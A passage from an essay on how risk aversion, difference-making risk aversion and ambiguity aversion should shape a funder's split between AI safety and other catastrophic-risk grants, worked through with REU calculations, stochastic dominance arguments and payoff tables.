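If every catastrophe is equally bad and every future in which humanity survives is equally good, two splits of the budget can differ only in their chance of survival. The split with the higher chance stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Under REU, a split with survival probability s is worth C + r(s)(V − C), where C is the value of catastrophe and V is the value of survival. This total rises with s as long as r is increasing, regardless of how r curves.

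The same goes for any rule that respects stochastic dominance, as almost every serious candidate does. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) knows of no widely discussed normative theory of choice that violates it. The usual argument for the principle is persuasive because, however good an outcome the dominated option might produce, the other option is at least as likely to produce one at least that good.

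Suppose AI poses a 10% risk and everything else poses an independent 2% risk, so the chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2%. If the whole budget could cut the AI risk by 0.5 percentage points or the other risk by 0.3 points, survival would rise to 0.905 × 0.98 = 88.69% with AI work and 0.90 × 0.983 = 88.47% with the other work. Splitting the budget to get half of each cut would give 88.58%. A risk-averse funder and a risk-seeking one should therefore both put everything into AI work, unless the budget could cut the other risk by more than about 0.54 points.

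This is compatible with the running example, where risk aversion moved the whole budget, because the weights of 0.84 and 0.64 are right only if the arrival date itself fixes how good the world will be. Suppose instead that each unit in the payoff table is a tenth of a percentage point off the chance of catastrophe, and that this chance starts at 10% in Short and 30% in Long. A funder who gave Long, the more dangerous state, the weight of 0.64 would fund other work. But the overall chance of survival is 82.68% with AI work and 82.38% with other work, so AI work dominates. The funder's mistake is to average the prospects within each state before applying the risk function. REU ranks final outcomes, and in this example survival is equally good in Long and Short.

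Real futures probably have more than two levels of value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines Dichotomy as the assumption that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or very good, whatever anyone does. One defence is that any decent civilisation would eventually work out what is best and pursue it. Forethought replies that a lasting dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care, and that groups with different values might divide up the resources of space and produce a future of middling value.

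Once there are middling futures, the attitude to risk matters again. In one of Forethought's examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable. Without the government, expected value is 99% of the maximum, and with it 95%, so expected value rejects the government. A funder with r(p) = p² also rejects it, by 98% to 95%. With the much more cautious r(p) = p⁶, the score without the government falls to about 94%, and the funder accepts the loss of value as the price of safety. (Futures worse than extinction complicate this further, and *Should longtermists recommend hastening* argues that a risk-sensitive rule can sometimes even favour an earlier human extinction.)

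### Insurance, steady gains and lottery tickets

When outcomes can have more than two levels of value, it matters whether a grant makes the worst ones less likely or the best ones more likely. Buchak compares three programmes that add the same expected value in different ways. In her example, the world is worth −100 after a disaster such as nuclear war, 100 after something wonderful such as the settlement of other galaxies, and 0 otherwise. Existential insurance lowers the probability of the disaster by one percentage point. An existential lottery ticket raises the probability of the wonderful outcome by one percentage point. A steady increase programme, such as handing out malaria nets, adds slightly more than one unit of value if neither the disaster nor the wonderful outcome happens.

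All three raise expected value by exactly 1. A risk-averse person prefers the insurance to the steady programme and the steady programme to the lottery ticket. If disaster and wonder start with a 5% chance each (an invented figure) and r(p) = p², the insurance raises REU by 1.91, the steady programme by 1.00 and the lottery ticket by 0.11. A person who seeks risk reverses the order. Caution about the state of the world is therefore no reason to choose malaria nets over preventing nuclear war when the two have equal expected value, although many people who prefer nets would call themselves risk-averse. (Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, can favour the steady programme.)

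The ranking is less useful for dividing money between AI safety and pandemic preparedness, since both are insurance. It favours one over the other only if the disasters differ in how bad they are. Suppose an AI takeover leaves the future worth 0, a pandemic leaves a damaged civilisation worth 50, and the future is otherwise worth 100. Each disaster has a 10% chance, and at most one of them happens. The budget can cut the chance of takeover by half a percentage point or the chance of the pandemic by a whole percentage point, either of which adds 0.5 in expected value. With r(p) = p², the first cut adds 0.85 to REU and the second adds 0.81. REU therefore favours AI work, but a pandemic programme about 6% more effective would reverse that. When the stakes are this similar, uncertainty about how well either programme works matters far more than the shape of the risk function.

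### When hedging between charities makes sense

Buchak gives a risk-averse donor one reason to split. Suppose a donor has $200 for two charities whose approaches are equally likely to work well. Each $100 given to a charity does 2 units of good if its approach works well and 1 unit if it doesn't. Returns are linear, so expected value gives no reason to split.

The risk-averse donor prefers to give $100 to each, unless the two charities always succeed or fail together. With a 50% chance of success for each charity and r(p) = p², the scores are as follows.

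| How the two successes are related | $200 to one charity | $100 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Independent | 2.5 | 2.625 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 2.5 | 3 |

In the bottom row, splitting removes the risk entirely, because exactly one of the two charities always succeeds. Splitting can also score higher when the charities aren't equally good. If the second charity's chance of success falls to 45% and the two are independent, splitting scores 2.58, while giving everything to the first charity scores 2.5 despite its higher expected value.

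This argument for hedging assumes that, apart from the effects of the donation, the world is equally good however things turn out. Under that assumption, splitting a donation between AI work and other catastrophic-risk work looks like a good hedge, since they do best in opposite states. Buchak describes three situations in which the assumption fails and a risk-averse donor may do better to give everything to one charity.

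The running example with unequal baselines illustrates the first case, in which one charity insures against a danger the world already faces. In Buchak's version, Charity A's vitamins work against a disease that may or may not be present, and the world is 3 units worse off if it is. With independent 50% chances, r(p) = p², and outcomes measured from the world without the disease, giving everything to Charity A scores 1.25, splitting scores 0.875, and giving everything to Charity B scores 0.5. Splitting scores lower than funding only Charity A because half the money goes to a charity that gives no extra help if the disease is present, which is when people most need it.

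Other donors can also make the baseline uneven. If they give Charity A at least $200 more than they give Charity B, a risk-averse donor with $200 should give it all to B, because total funding already favors A. A small foundation that wants humanity as a whole to hedge should therefore compare total spending on AI safety and on pandemics, and give only to whichever is underfunded. Buchak notes that splitting is again a reasonable hedge for all donors taken together, because their combined money is enough to change the overall balance.

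In the remaining situation, the donor is very uncertain about how good the rest of the world is. This uncertainty can be so wide that every rule that respects stochastic dominance selects the charity with the higher expected value.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

A cautious person can become more willing to take a risk when it is combined with other, unrelated risks. Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* considers a treatment that is equally likely to lower a patient's wellbeing by 1 unit or raise it by 2. With r(p) = p², the treatment scores −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so a cautious doctor withholds it. With 100 patients whose results are independent, the expected gain is 50 units and the chance of an overall loss is about 0.04%, so it would be strange to refuse. The doctor's decision changes at three patients, since two treatments together score −0.125 by the same formula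 and three score about +0.09.

Stefánsson's doctor chooses the other gambles too, but Tarsney shows that uncertainty nobody chose can have a similar effect. A funder who cares about the total value in the world is unsure about many things that no grant will change, such as how many other civilisations exist and whether life in them is good. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty, and requires it to be independent of both the option the funder picks and how well that option works out.

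Consider an action that has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. On its own, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, which guarantees that nobody dies. Now add the background value and pick any level of total value, say the equivalent of 1,000 lives. Success raises the total to that level if the background is up to two lives short, and failure lowers the total below it if the background is less than one life above. Success and failure are equally likely, but the range in which success helps is twice as wide as the range in which failure hurts. So the action raises the chance of reaching 1,000 unless the background is much more likely to fall in the narrow range than in the wide one. If the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives, the action raises the chance of reaching every level and therefore dominates doing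 nothing.

Backgrounds meet this condition if they are spread widely enough and have large tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls off no faster than exponentially. The tails of a normal distribution fall off too fast. Even with a modest spread, dominance requires nearly the same choices as expected value. Tarsney considers a background that is 95% likely to lie within 500 lives of its centre, and an action with a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving two lives. Expected value favours the action if the chance of saving lives is above 25%, while dominance requires the action if that chance is above about 25.2%.

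The constraint is looser for long shots. If the action might save 2,000 lives instead of two, expected value favours it at a probability of 0.025%, but it dominates only above about 0.3%. A later version of *Exceeding Expectations* estimates that, when the middle half of the background distribution spans a billion lives, a long shot needs a probability of at least around one in 100 million to dominate a certain benefit of 10 lives, however large its payoff. This limit matters to someone choosing between preventing extinction and handing out malaria nets, but much less to someone choosing between AI work and pandemic work. Those are both long shots at the same payoff, so the likelier one dominates even without background uncertainty.

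Economists have found the same effect with money. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) proves that anyone who respects stochastic dominance must accept an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 if their wealth already varies independently of the bet, with large tails and a standard deviation of $200. Investors with $100,000 in shares face more variation than that in a day. People nevertheless reject such bets. In a survey the paper cites, 71% of wealthy bank clients turned down an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. The most likely explanation is that people judge each bet by itself and forget the rest of their wealth. A donor who splits a small gift out of concern for how the world turns out may also be judging the gift by itself.

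In the running example, a cautious funder might prefer an even split, which does about the same amount of good in either state, to putting everything into AI work. Tarsney's theorem gives a spread of background value that is enough to rule out this preference. If the background has exponential tails, AI work dominates the even split when the middle half of the distribution spans about 14 units. That is a tiny spread for anyone uncertain about the value of the whole universe, because the units are on the scale of a single budget.

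But that calculation assumes that the value of the rest of the world doesn't depend on when AI arrives. If Short and Long have different baselines, some of the uncertainty about the world's value comes from uncertainty about when AI arrives, which also determines which grants work best. Suppose Long is 1,000 units worse than Short. Without any other uncertainty, the funder with r(p) = p² puts everything into pandemic and nuclear work. Adding independent background uncertainty makes AI work dominate only if the middle half of its distribution spans at least about 1,700 units, or 1.7 times the gap between the two states. So the argument works only if the value unconnected with AI is more uncertain than the value that depends on when AI arrives.

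Tarsney has reasons to think that it is. Nobody knows an upper limit on the number of galaxies, and one prior that cosmologists have proposed for the size of the universe has very large tails. A funder who gives even a little credence to such a distribution inherits those tails. If distant life is at all common, its total value could vary by far more than anything that happens on Earth. (Tarsney sets aside the possibility that the universe is infinite, which causes at least as much trouble for expected value.)

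Some of this uncertainty is still correlated with the payoffs, despite the distance. A funder may be unsure how much the welfare of minds very unlike human ones counts. The answer affects both the value of alien civilisations and the value of a future full of digital minds, which AI work might protect or prevent. If AI work has the higher expected value on every answer, and the background is wide enough on each, AI work still dominates overall. If pandemic work has the higher expected value on some answers and AI work on others, Tarsney's theorem no longer guarantees that either one dominates.

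## Risk aversion about the difference one makes

Aversion to spread in how the whole world turns out seldom gives a funder a reason to split a budget between AI work and other catastrophic-risk work. But many cautious donors have a narrower worry, that AI will arrive at the wrong time for the projects they chose and their own money will have achieved very little. Difference-making risk aversion is an aversion to spread in how much good one's own money adds. A funder with this attitude ignores the baselines, which can be enough to produce a split in the running example.

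### Two ways to measure a difference

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines risk aversion about the difference one makes and presents the main case against it. The paper starts from benevolence, which in its purest form means preferring one option to another exactly when the first is better. Many people who want to do good instead describe their aim as making the biggest difference they can. Whether the two aims lead to the same choices depends partly on how one measures a difference.

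One measure of the difference one makes is direct causal credit. In the paper's example, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child drowning in a pond with room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child. She gets credit for the rescue, but the child is no better off than if Abdullah had jumped in, and she may have put the child in more danger. A foundation acts like Jacinta if it rushes to fund a vaccine laboratory that a better-informed donor was about to fund.

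The other measure is how much better the world goes if a person acts than if they do nothing. By that measure, Jacinta achieved nothing or did slight harm. The added good in the running example is this kind of difference, and "difference-making" refers to it from here on.

Even this measure can lead someone to hope for a worse outcome. Suppose Jon hears of a landslide in a nearby town and plans to join the rescue. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon cares only about the size of the difference he makes, he will hope for the severe landslide. Similarly, a funder who has put everything into AI work might hope that AI arrives soon, because the money then does 10 units of good instead of 2, even if early arrival is worse for everyone. Greaves and colleagues doubt that this preference is benevolent, but it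 can't lead Jon to act badly, because he has no control over the landslide. If he could control it, the extra deaths would count against the difference he made.

Maximising the expected difference is also harmless in practice, since it leads to the same choices as maximising the expected value of the world. Problems arise when people add risk aversion. In another of the paper's examples, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and thinks that each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If the two chances are independent, splitting the money cuts the chance that he achieves nothing to 25%. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* describes this risk aversion similarly, as an aversion to doing no tangible good or causing harm, and uses it to score projects.

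### The split in the running example

Applying risk-weighted expected utility (REU) only to the good that the funding adds means setting the baseline to zero in both states. Putting a share x of the budget into AI work then yields 1 + 9x in Short and 8 − 6x in Long. These are equal when x = 7/15, or about 47%.

When the AI share x is above 7/15, the money does more good in Short, so Short is the better state. With a credence of 0.6 and r(p) = p², Short gets a weight of 0.36, and the REU is 5.48 − 0.6x, which falls as x rises. When x is below 7/15, Long is the better state and gets a weight of 0.16. The REU is then 2.12 + 6.6x, which rises with x. The best share is therefore 7/15, where the budget adds 5.2 units in both Short and Long. Putting everything into AI work would add 6.8 units on average, so the funder gives up 1.6 units, almost a quarter of the expected good, to be certain of the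 amount.

The same two formulas appeared under world risk aversion, but a large gap between the baselines determined which state was worse, so only one formula applied and all the money went to one side. Without baselines, the split determines which state is worse. Moving money into AI work helps until Short is no longer the worse state. After that, it takes money from work that would help in the other state, which is now worse.

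A mildly cautious funder puts the whole budget into AI work instead of splitting it. Moving money to AI work is worthwhile whenever Short's weight is above 0.4, the same threshold as under expected value. With r(p) = p^1.5, Short's weight is about 0.46.

Diminishing utility can also produce a split. Suppose the funder values added good by its logarithm, so that going from 2 units to 4 counts as much as going from 4 to 8. The best share maximises

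0.6 log(1 + 9x) + 0.4 log(8 − 6x),

which requires 5.4/(1 + 9x) = 2.4/(8 − 6x). The solution is x ≈ 0.756, so about 76% goes to AI work. (Square-root returns also gave 76%, but that is a coincidence. Here returns are linear, and the split comes from the funder's attitude.) If the funder values added good by its square root instead, everything goes to AI work.

| Rule applied to added good | AI share | Added in Short | Added in Long | Expected good |
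|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100% | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Logarithm | 76% | 7.8 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| REU with r(p) = p² | 47% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

These splits depend on treating each payoff as certain once the state is known. Suppose instead that each unit is a tenth of a percentage point off the chance of a catastrophe, and that the funder takes credit only for a catastrophe that the money really averts. Every allocation then has two possible results, averting a catastrophe or making no difference. The chance of averting one is 0.68% if everything goes to AI work and 0.52% with the 7/15 split. As with catastrophe and survival, REU favours the higher chance, so the reason to split disappears. (The logarithm gives no answer, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.)

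A funder who counts success this way may not want to fund either kind of work. With r(p) = p², a 0.68% chance gets a weight of about 0.005%. A programme certain to do one unit of good, such as handing out malaria nets, would beat AI work unless averting the catastrophe were worth more than about 21,600 units. For a funder who maximises expected value, the threshold is about 147 units.

The 47% share therefore suits only a funder who values lowering the risk in itself, even if the catastrophe was never going to happen. That view is reasonable, since repairing a cracked dam is worthwhile even if the next ten years turn out to be dry. But many donors are cautious because they fear having made no difference, and the view doesn't reflect that fear.

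### Choosing a worse prospect for the world

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion can't be purely benevolent, because it can lead a person to choose a stochastically dominated option. Their example, "Swap and sweeten", involves a fair coin that decides how good the world will be and a small bonus, b.

| Total value of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
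| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + b |

If b is zero, A and B both give the world an even chance of 10 or 20. They differ only in which side of the coin gives which result, and with a fair coin that shouldn't matter to anyone who cares about the world. If b is slightly larger than zero, B dominates A, because both options are certain to yield at least 10 and have an even chance of yielding at least 20, but only B has a chance of yielding 20 + b.

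The difference the agent makes is distributed quite differently. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + b on tails. An agent who is risk-averse about this difference will choose A if b is small enough. With r(p) = p², A scores 10 and B scores (20 + b)/4, so the agent chooses A unless b is at least 20. If b is 18, the agent chooses A even though the world would be worth 24 on average under B and 15 under A. B looks risky only because the agent ignores the baseline, since B adds nothing when the world is already fairly well off and a great deal when the world would otherwise be at zero.

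The 7/15 split can fail in the same way. Suppose that without the funder's money the world would be worth 0 in Short and 4 in Long. The split then gives a 60% chance of a world worth 5.2 and a 40% chance of one worth 9.2. Putting everything into AI work gives a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 6, which stochastically dominates the split.

*Against Diversification* uses this kind of reasoning to urge donors not to diversify across charities or causes. This advice goes too far, because whether a split is dominated depends on the baselines. If Long starts better than Short by up to 4.8 units, some larger AI share dominates the 7/15 split. If the gap is wider, or if Short starts better, no larger AI share dominates it unless the funder is also uncertain about the rest of the world. A gap as small as 4.8 units is unlikely, so uncertainty about the rest of the world is the more realistic threat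 to the split.

A defender of the split could reject stochastic dominance and accept only the weaker principle that one should never choose an option that is worse in some states and better in none. Difference-making risk aversion satisfies that principle when one person acts alone. But the defender would have to explain why 20 on heads and 10 on tails is better for the world than 10 on heads and 20 on tails. In *On the desire to make a difference*, a talk based on the paper, Greaves finds this objection harder to resist than one about people who act together.

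### Two cautious funders

In the other objection, two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project is certain to save two lives but also does a small harm, equivalent to losing h lives. Each risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and if both donors choose risky projects, exactly one succeeds.

With r(p) = p², a risky project scores 1 and a safe one scores 2 − h, so each donor chooses the safe project if h is below 1. Together they save four lives and do 2h of harm, although both know that two risky projects would certainly have saved four lives without the harm. If h is 0.9, this avoidable harm is equivalent to 1.8 lives.

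Something similar could happen to an AI funder and a biosecurity funder, since AI work does best if AI arrives early and biosecurity does best if it arrives late. Suppose each has the same size budget as in the running example, a credence of 0.6 in Short and the risk function r(p) = p². Each can spend everything in its own field or hedge by putting 7/15 into AI work and the rest into other catastrophic-risk work. Hedging requires hiring staff for a second field, which reduces the good each funder does by a quarter of a unit. A hedged budget then scores 4.95, compared with 4.88 for AI work alone and 2.12 for biosecurity alone, so both funders hedge.

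| What the two funders do | Total added in Short | Total added in Long |
|---|---|---|
| Both hedge | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Each funds its own field | 11 | 10 |

The two funders would have done more good by each staying in its own field, whenever AI arrived. This result depends on the cost of hedging. Without that cost, two hedged budgets would add 10.4 units in either state, more than the 10 that unhedged budgets add in Long. Hedging is worse in both states only if it costs each funder more than 0.2 units, and above 0.32 units the AI funder stops hedging. So the objection shows only that separate hedging can waste money.

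Benevolent people with no special interest in their own contribution can also fail to coordinate. Two friends who can't contact each other may go to different restaurants because each has guessed wrongly about the other. They may also meet at the one they both like less, because each expects the other to go there. Greaves and colleagues blame such failures on false beliefs or poor communication. To exclude them, they define a stricter failure, which they call strong collective defeat. It occurs when people agree on the probabilities, yet every stable combination of choices is worse than some other combination whatever happens. (A combination is stable if nobody would want to change their own choice alone.)

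People who maximise the expected value of the world and agree on what is valuable can't suffer strong collective defeat. The combination of choices with the highest expected value is stable, because no one can improve on it by changing only their own, and no other combination can be better in every state. Rio and Renzo do suffer strong collective defeat, because each prefers the safe project whatever the other does.

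The argument has a gap, because two people who care only about the world can also suffer strong collective defeat if one is more risk-averse about it than the other. Greaves and colleagues give two possible responses. One is that such people aren't both truly benevolent, and the other is that their problem is a failure to coordinate their attitudes to risk, which the definition could exclude. Greaves also mentions a doubt about the whole argument, that neither donor can make both of them change. Real AI and biosecurity funders also often disagree about when AI will arrive, so their caution might not be the cause of a poor joint result.

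If the two funders were risk-averse about the good they do together, each would stay in its own field. Their combined total would be 11 or 10, which scores 10.36, compared with 9.9 if they both hedged. But it is hard to say why the group should stop at two funders, and Greaves and colleagues suspect that widening the group will lead back to ordinary concern for how good the world is. A single foundation can also suffer as Rio and Renzo did, if its AI and biosecurity officers each hedge to protect their own record.

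### Caution as a rule of thumb

Some defenders of difference-making risk aversion accept that total value is what ultimately matters. They say that people know much more about what their own grants will add than about how good the rest of the world will be, so they should be risk-averse about what their grants add. Similarly, children in general may fare better if all parents look after their own children first than if everyone tries to look after all children equally, because parents know their own children best.

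Being unable to estimate the baselines is a good reason for funders to estimate added good instead of total value, but it doesn't show that they should be averse to spread in added good. They can still maximise expected added good.

Uncertainty about the rest of the world also makes caution harder to defend, because enough of it makes AI work dominate the 7/15 split, as it did the even split. By the theorem of Mu and colleagues, a standard deviation of about 7 units is enough if the uncertainty is independent of when AI arrives and follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. A funder who defends the split by citing ignorance about the rest of the world is probably uncertain by far more than 7 units.

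One suggested safeguard against choosing a dominated option is to check that the cautious option's worst result is better than the risky option's. When the value of the rest of the world doesn't depend on the grants, this test is reliable only if that value has a lower bound. The 7/15 split passes the test, since its worst result is 5.2 and that of AI work is 2. But if the value of the rest of the world follows a Laplace distribution, it has no lower bound, and the split can still be dominated.

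Judging each risk without regard to one's other risks is an example of what economists call narrow framing. Mu and colleagues cite a proof by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker that people who do this will make choices that are dominated when taken together, unless their attitude to a gamble never depends on how much they already have. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao makes the related argument that when people consider a long series of choices as a whole, all but the most risk-averse would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. This argument is less persuasive for bets on when AI will arrive. Even if a hundred AI grants test different ideas, they will mostly succeed or fail together if their value depends mainly on AI arriving early.

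The rule-of-thumb defence therefore answers the dominance objection only if the funder can tell when a cautious choice is dominated, which requires some knowledge of the baselines. It doesn't answer the objection about Rio and Renzo, because they lose by following the rule.

### Whether making a difference matters in itself

Another defence gives up the claim that only total value matters. If making a difference is good in itself, it may be reasonable to want to be sure of making one.

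People do seem to care about what a person's actions actually cause. If two people drive home drunk, equally likely to kill someone, and only one hits a child who runs into the road, most people judge that driver more harshly. Someone who shares this reaction may think a grant that saved lives is morally better than an equally promising one that saved nobody. But if being the cause is always valuable, Jacinta gains something by jumping in ahead of Abdullah. A defender of this view could deny credit to anyone who makes a good outcome less likely. Jacinta would then get no credit, but Rio and Renzo would still choose the safe projects, since each of those saves lives.

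A different argument is that improvement has its own value. Many people think that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and gets worse, even if both contain the same total happiness. Perhaps it is also better for the world to improve than simply to be good. However, improvement is measured against the past, whereas added good is measured against what would have happened otherwise. The two can differ sharply for existential risk. If a grant prevents a nuclear war, life goes on as it did the day before, so a donor who valued improvement over time would see little value in the grant.

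Wanting a difference to be made need not be self-centred. Suppose a philanthropist moves millions of dollars from programmes for malnourished children to improving conditions at insect farms, despite believing there is only a 1% chance that insects can feel anything. A bystander who doesn't care about the philanthropist's record of making a difference might still object that the money will almost certainly achieve nothing. The same bystander might think it tragic if humanity spent everything on preventing an AI takeover that was never going to happen.

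If what matters is the difference that everyone makes together, Rio and Renzo have no reason to choose the safe projects. But then a small funder also has little reason to hedge. As under world risk aversion, it should give everything to whichever kind of work other donors have underfunded. The dominance objection also still applies, because a whole community could face the choice in "Swap and sweeten". If that community cared about difference-making as well as the state of the world, choosing A would sacrifice total value for something else it valued.

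### A meaningful life

Greaves and colleagues suspect that many cautious donors are motivated by wanting their lives to be meaningful. Giving up a comfortable income to save hundreds of children from malaria is a significant achievement, but someone who gives the same amount to prevent human extinction will almost certainly make no difference, and may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. This feeling gives a donor a reason to be cautious about their own contribution, but the same reason doesn't apply to the state of the world.

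This explains the attitude but doesn't make it benevolent, though Greaves and colleagues don't claim that it is therefore wrong. Someone who thinks morality includes more than doing good can give some weight to the meaning of their own life. But Greaves and colleagues point out that most of these donors wanted to find meaning through benevolence. It is odd for them to think that caution makes their lives more meaningful once they see that it can make the world worse. This reply works well against a donor who wants above all to be benevolent, but less well against one who simply wants to have helped somebody. Foundation trustees are in a different position, since the money is meant for a public purpose, not for making their own lives meaningful.

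Embarrassment may explain some of this caution too. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, says donors often keep their wealth in a single company's shares but give only to heavily tested charities. In Lewars's experience as a donation adviser, a failed grant hurts more than a failed investment, partly because the donor has to explain it to a spouse or to the friend who recommended the charity. Lewars thinks most donors would give up after a year if they took as much risk with their grants as with their wealth.

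If that is true, caution can do more good overall by keeping people giving. In the running example, AI work does about 1.3 times as much expected good as the 7/15 split. Suppose a donor would give for 14 years with the split but for only 10 after putting everything into AI work. If the budget and payoffs are the same each year, that donor should split. This reason is compatible with maximising expected value and avoids both objections. It applies only to donors who would actually stop giving, and a few sure successes alongside the risky grants might be enough to keep them going. Lewars suggests starting with 70% in evidence-backed giving and the rest in riskier funds and projects.

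### Changing the comparison

Some people who sympathise with difference-making risk aversion have tried to repair it, partly because the usual version can discourage people from doing anything at all. Suppose that either acting or doing nothing will lead to a tornado, but not both, and that nobody can foresee which. Each has a 50% chance of doing so, so the world's prospects are the same either way. But compared with doing nothing, acting either prevents a tornado or causes one, and a risk-averse difference-maker prefers to avoid that gamble. Almost any large grant could have unforeseeable effects of this kind.

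An S-shaped utility function solves this problem. It gives large losses less than proportional weight, just as it does large gains, so causing a tornado and preventing one cancel out. But an agent who uses it is still as cautious as before when choosing between options that only do good. The agent still chooses A in "Swap and sweeten" when the bonus is small, and Rio and Renzo still choose the safe projects when the harm is small.

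In another revision, the agent compares an option's worst outcome with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and its best with the best, rather than comparing outcomes on the same side of the coin. In "Swap and sweeten", doing nothing gives 0 or 10, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 20 + b. A therefore adds 10 to both the worst and best outcomes, while B adds 10 to the worst and 10 + b to the best. The agent now chooses B, and the method never selects a dominated option.

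This revision can keep the 7/15 split. If one state is far worse than the other however the funder divides the money, sorting the outcomes still matches each state with itself, so the added good is the same as before. But if there is enough independent uncertainty about the rest of the world, AI work dominates and the revised rule selects it. The funder therefore does need to know something about the baselines. The revision also doesn't help Rio and Renzo. If Renzo chooses the risky project, the total without Rio's help is 0 or 4. If Rio also chooses the risky project, the total is always 4, which adds 4 to the worst outcome and nothing to the best. The safe project adds 2 − h to both, so a cautious Rio still prefers it.

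Other revisions question the comparison with doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, but for a foundation it could mean leaving the money in the bank or repeating last year's grants. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the funder in the running example, with r(p) = p², measures the good it does relative to last year's allocation. Moving a tenth of the budget to AI work gains 0.9 in Short and loses 0.6 in Long. With weights of 0.36 and 0.64, the result is a loss of 0.06. Moving a tenth away from AI work gains 0.6 in Long and loses 0.9 in Short. With weights of 0.16 and 0.84, the result is a loss of 0.66. The funder therefore keeps last year's allocation, whatever it was.

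An agent could avoid favouring the status quo by measuring each option against one chosen at random, on the grounds that someone who knew nothing about the options would choose this way. But if the funder imagines tossing a coin to assign each dollar to one of the two kinds of work, the baseline is very close to an even split. By the same calculation, the funder will then stay at an even split.

The agent could instead compare the options directly. In "Swap and sweeten", choosing B over A loses 10 on heads and gains 10 + b on tails, while choosing A over B gains 10 on heads and loses 10 + b on tails. B has both the larger gain and the smaller loss, so the agent chooses it. By the same reasoning, Rio and Renzo choose the risky projects. Such comparisons avoid both objections, but Greaves and colleagues warn that they can produce cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Ranking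 each option by its results against all the others removes the cycles, but then adding a third option can change which of the other two ranks higher.

In the running example, comparing the options directly also leads to spending the whole budget on AI work rather than splitting it. Moving a tenth of the budget to AI work scores −0.06 and moving it back scores −0.66, so the allocation with more AI work is preferred in every comparison.

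## Ambiguity aversion

Every rule so far has started from a single credence in Short, usually 0.6, although the forecasts could support almost anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A funder may doubt that any single number is justified and may not want to base a budget on one. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. It differs from risk aversion, which is a reaction to spread in the outcomes.

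### Known and unknown odds

Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 balls, each either red or black, in unknown proportions. When people can win $100 by drawing a red ball from the urn of their choice, many choose the first. When the prize is for a black ball instead, they choose the first urn again. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both choices. The first choice implies that red has less than a 50% chance there, and the second implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

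Risk aversion can't explain the pattern either. Each bet pays $100 or nothing, so risk-weighted expected utility ranks the bets by their chance of winning, and at least one colour in the second urn must have a 50% or higher chance of being drawn.

The example comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately. They act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't expect the worst. A minority of the people he questioned preferred the unknown odds, and he thought these people were no less reasonable.

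Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that ambiguity aversion in experiments is a mistake. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, so people learn to be wary and stay wary in experiments where nobody can rig anything. If that is right, wariness makes sense for a funder who hears about AI timelines mainly from grant applicants, who can choose which forecasts to cite. It makes less sense for a funder who has collected the forecasts independently.

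### Two rules for sets of credences

A funder who can't settle on one probability function can use a credal set, which contains every probability function that seems reasonable. With only two states, a function amounts to a credence in Short, so the set can be a range such as 0.3 to 0.7. Each option then has a range of expected values. Maxmin expected utility ranks options by the lowest value in that range:

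V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) u(f(s))

Here C is the credal set, f is the option, and u(f(s)) is the utility of what f produces in state s. (Plain maximin looks for the worst state instead of the worst credence.)

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences fit this rule. One of their conditions, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. Another, certainty-independence, requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with the same guaranteed outcome. Expected utility requires the preference to stay the same when both are mixed with any third option, so a mixture of two equally good options can never be better than both. Certainty-independence is weaker and allows the mixture to be better. With linear returns, splitting a budget between two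 options is such a mixture.

Maxmin expected utility is extremely cautious because it ignores everything except the lowest expected value. Alpha-maximin also gives some weight to the highest:

V(f) = (1 − α) × lowest expected utility + α × highest expected utility

In Buchak's version, a person with α below 0.5 is ambiguity-averse, and α = 0 gives maxmin expected utility. Greaves and colleagues attach α to the lowest value rather than the highest, so in their paper a high α means ambiguity aversion.

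### The split in the running example

Suppose the funder's credal set runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and the baseline is flat, meaning that without the funder's money the world would be equally good in Short and Long. If a share x goes to AI work, the expected good at each end of the set is

- with a credence of 0.3: 5.9 − 1.5x
- with a credence of 0.7: 3.1 + 4.5x

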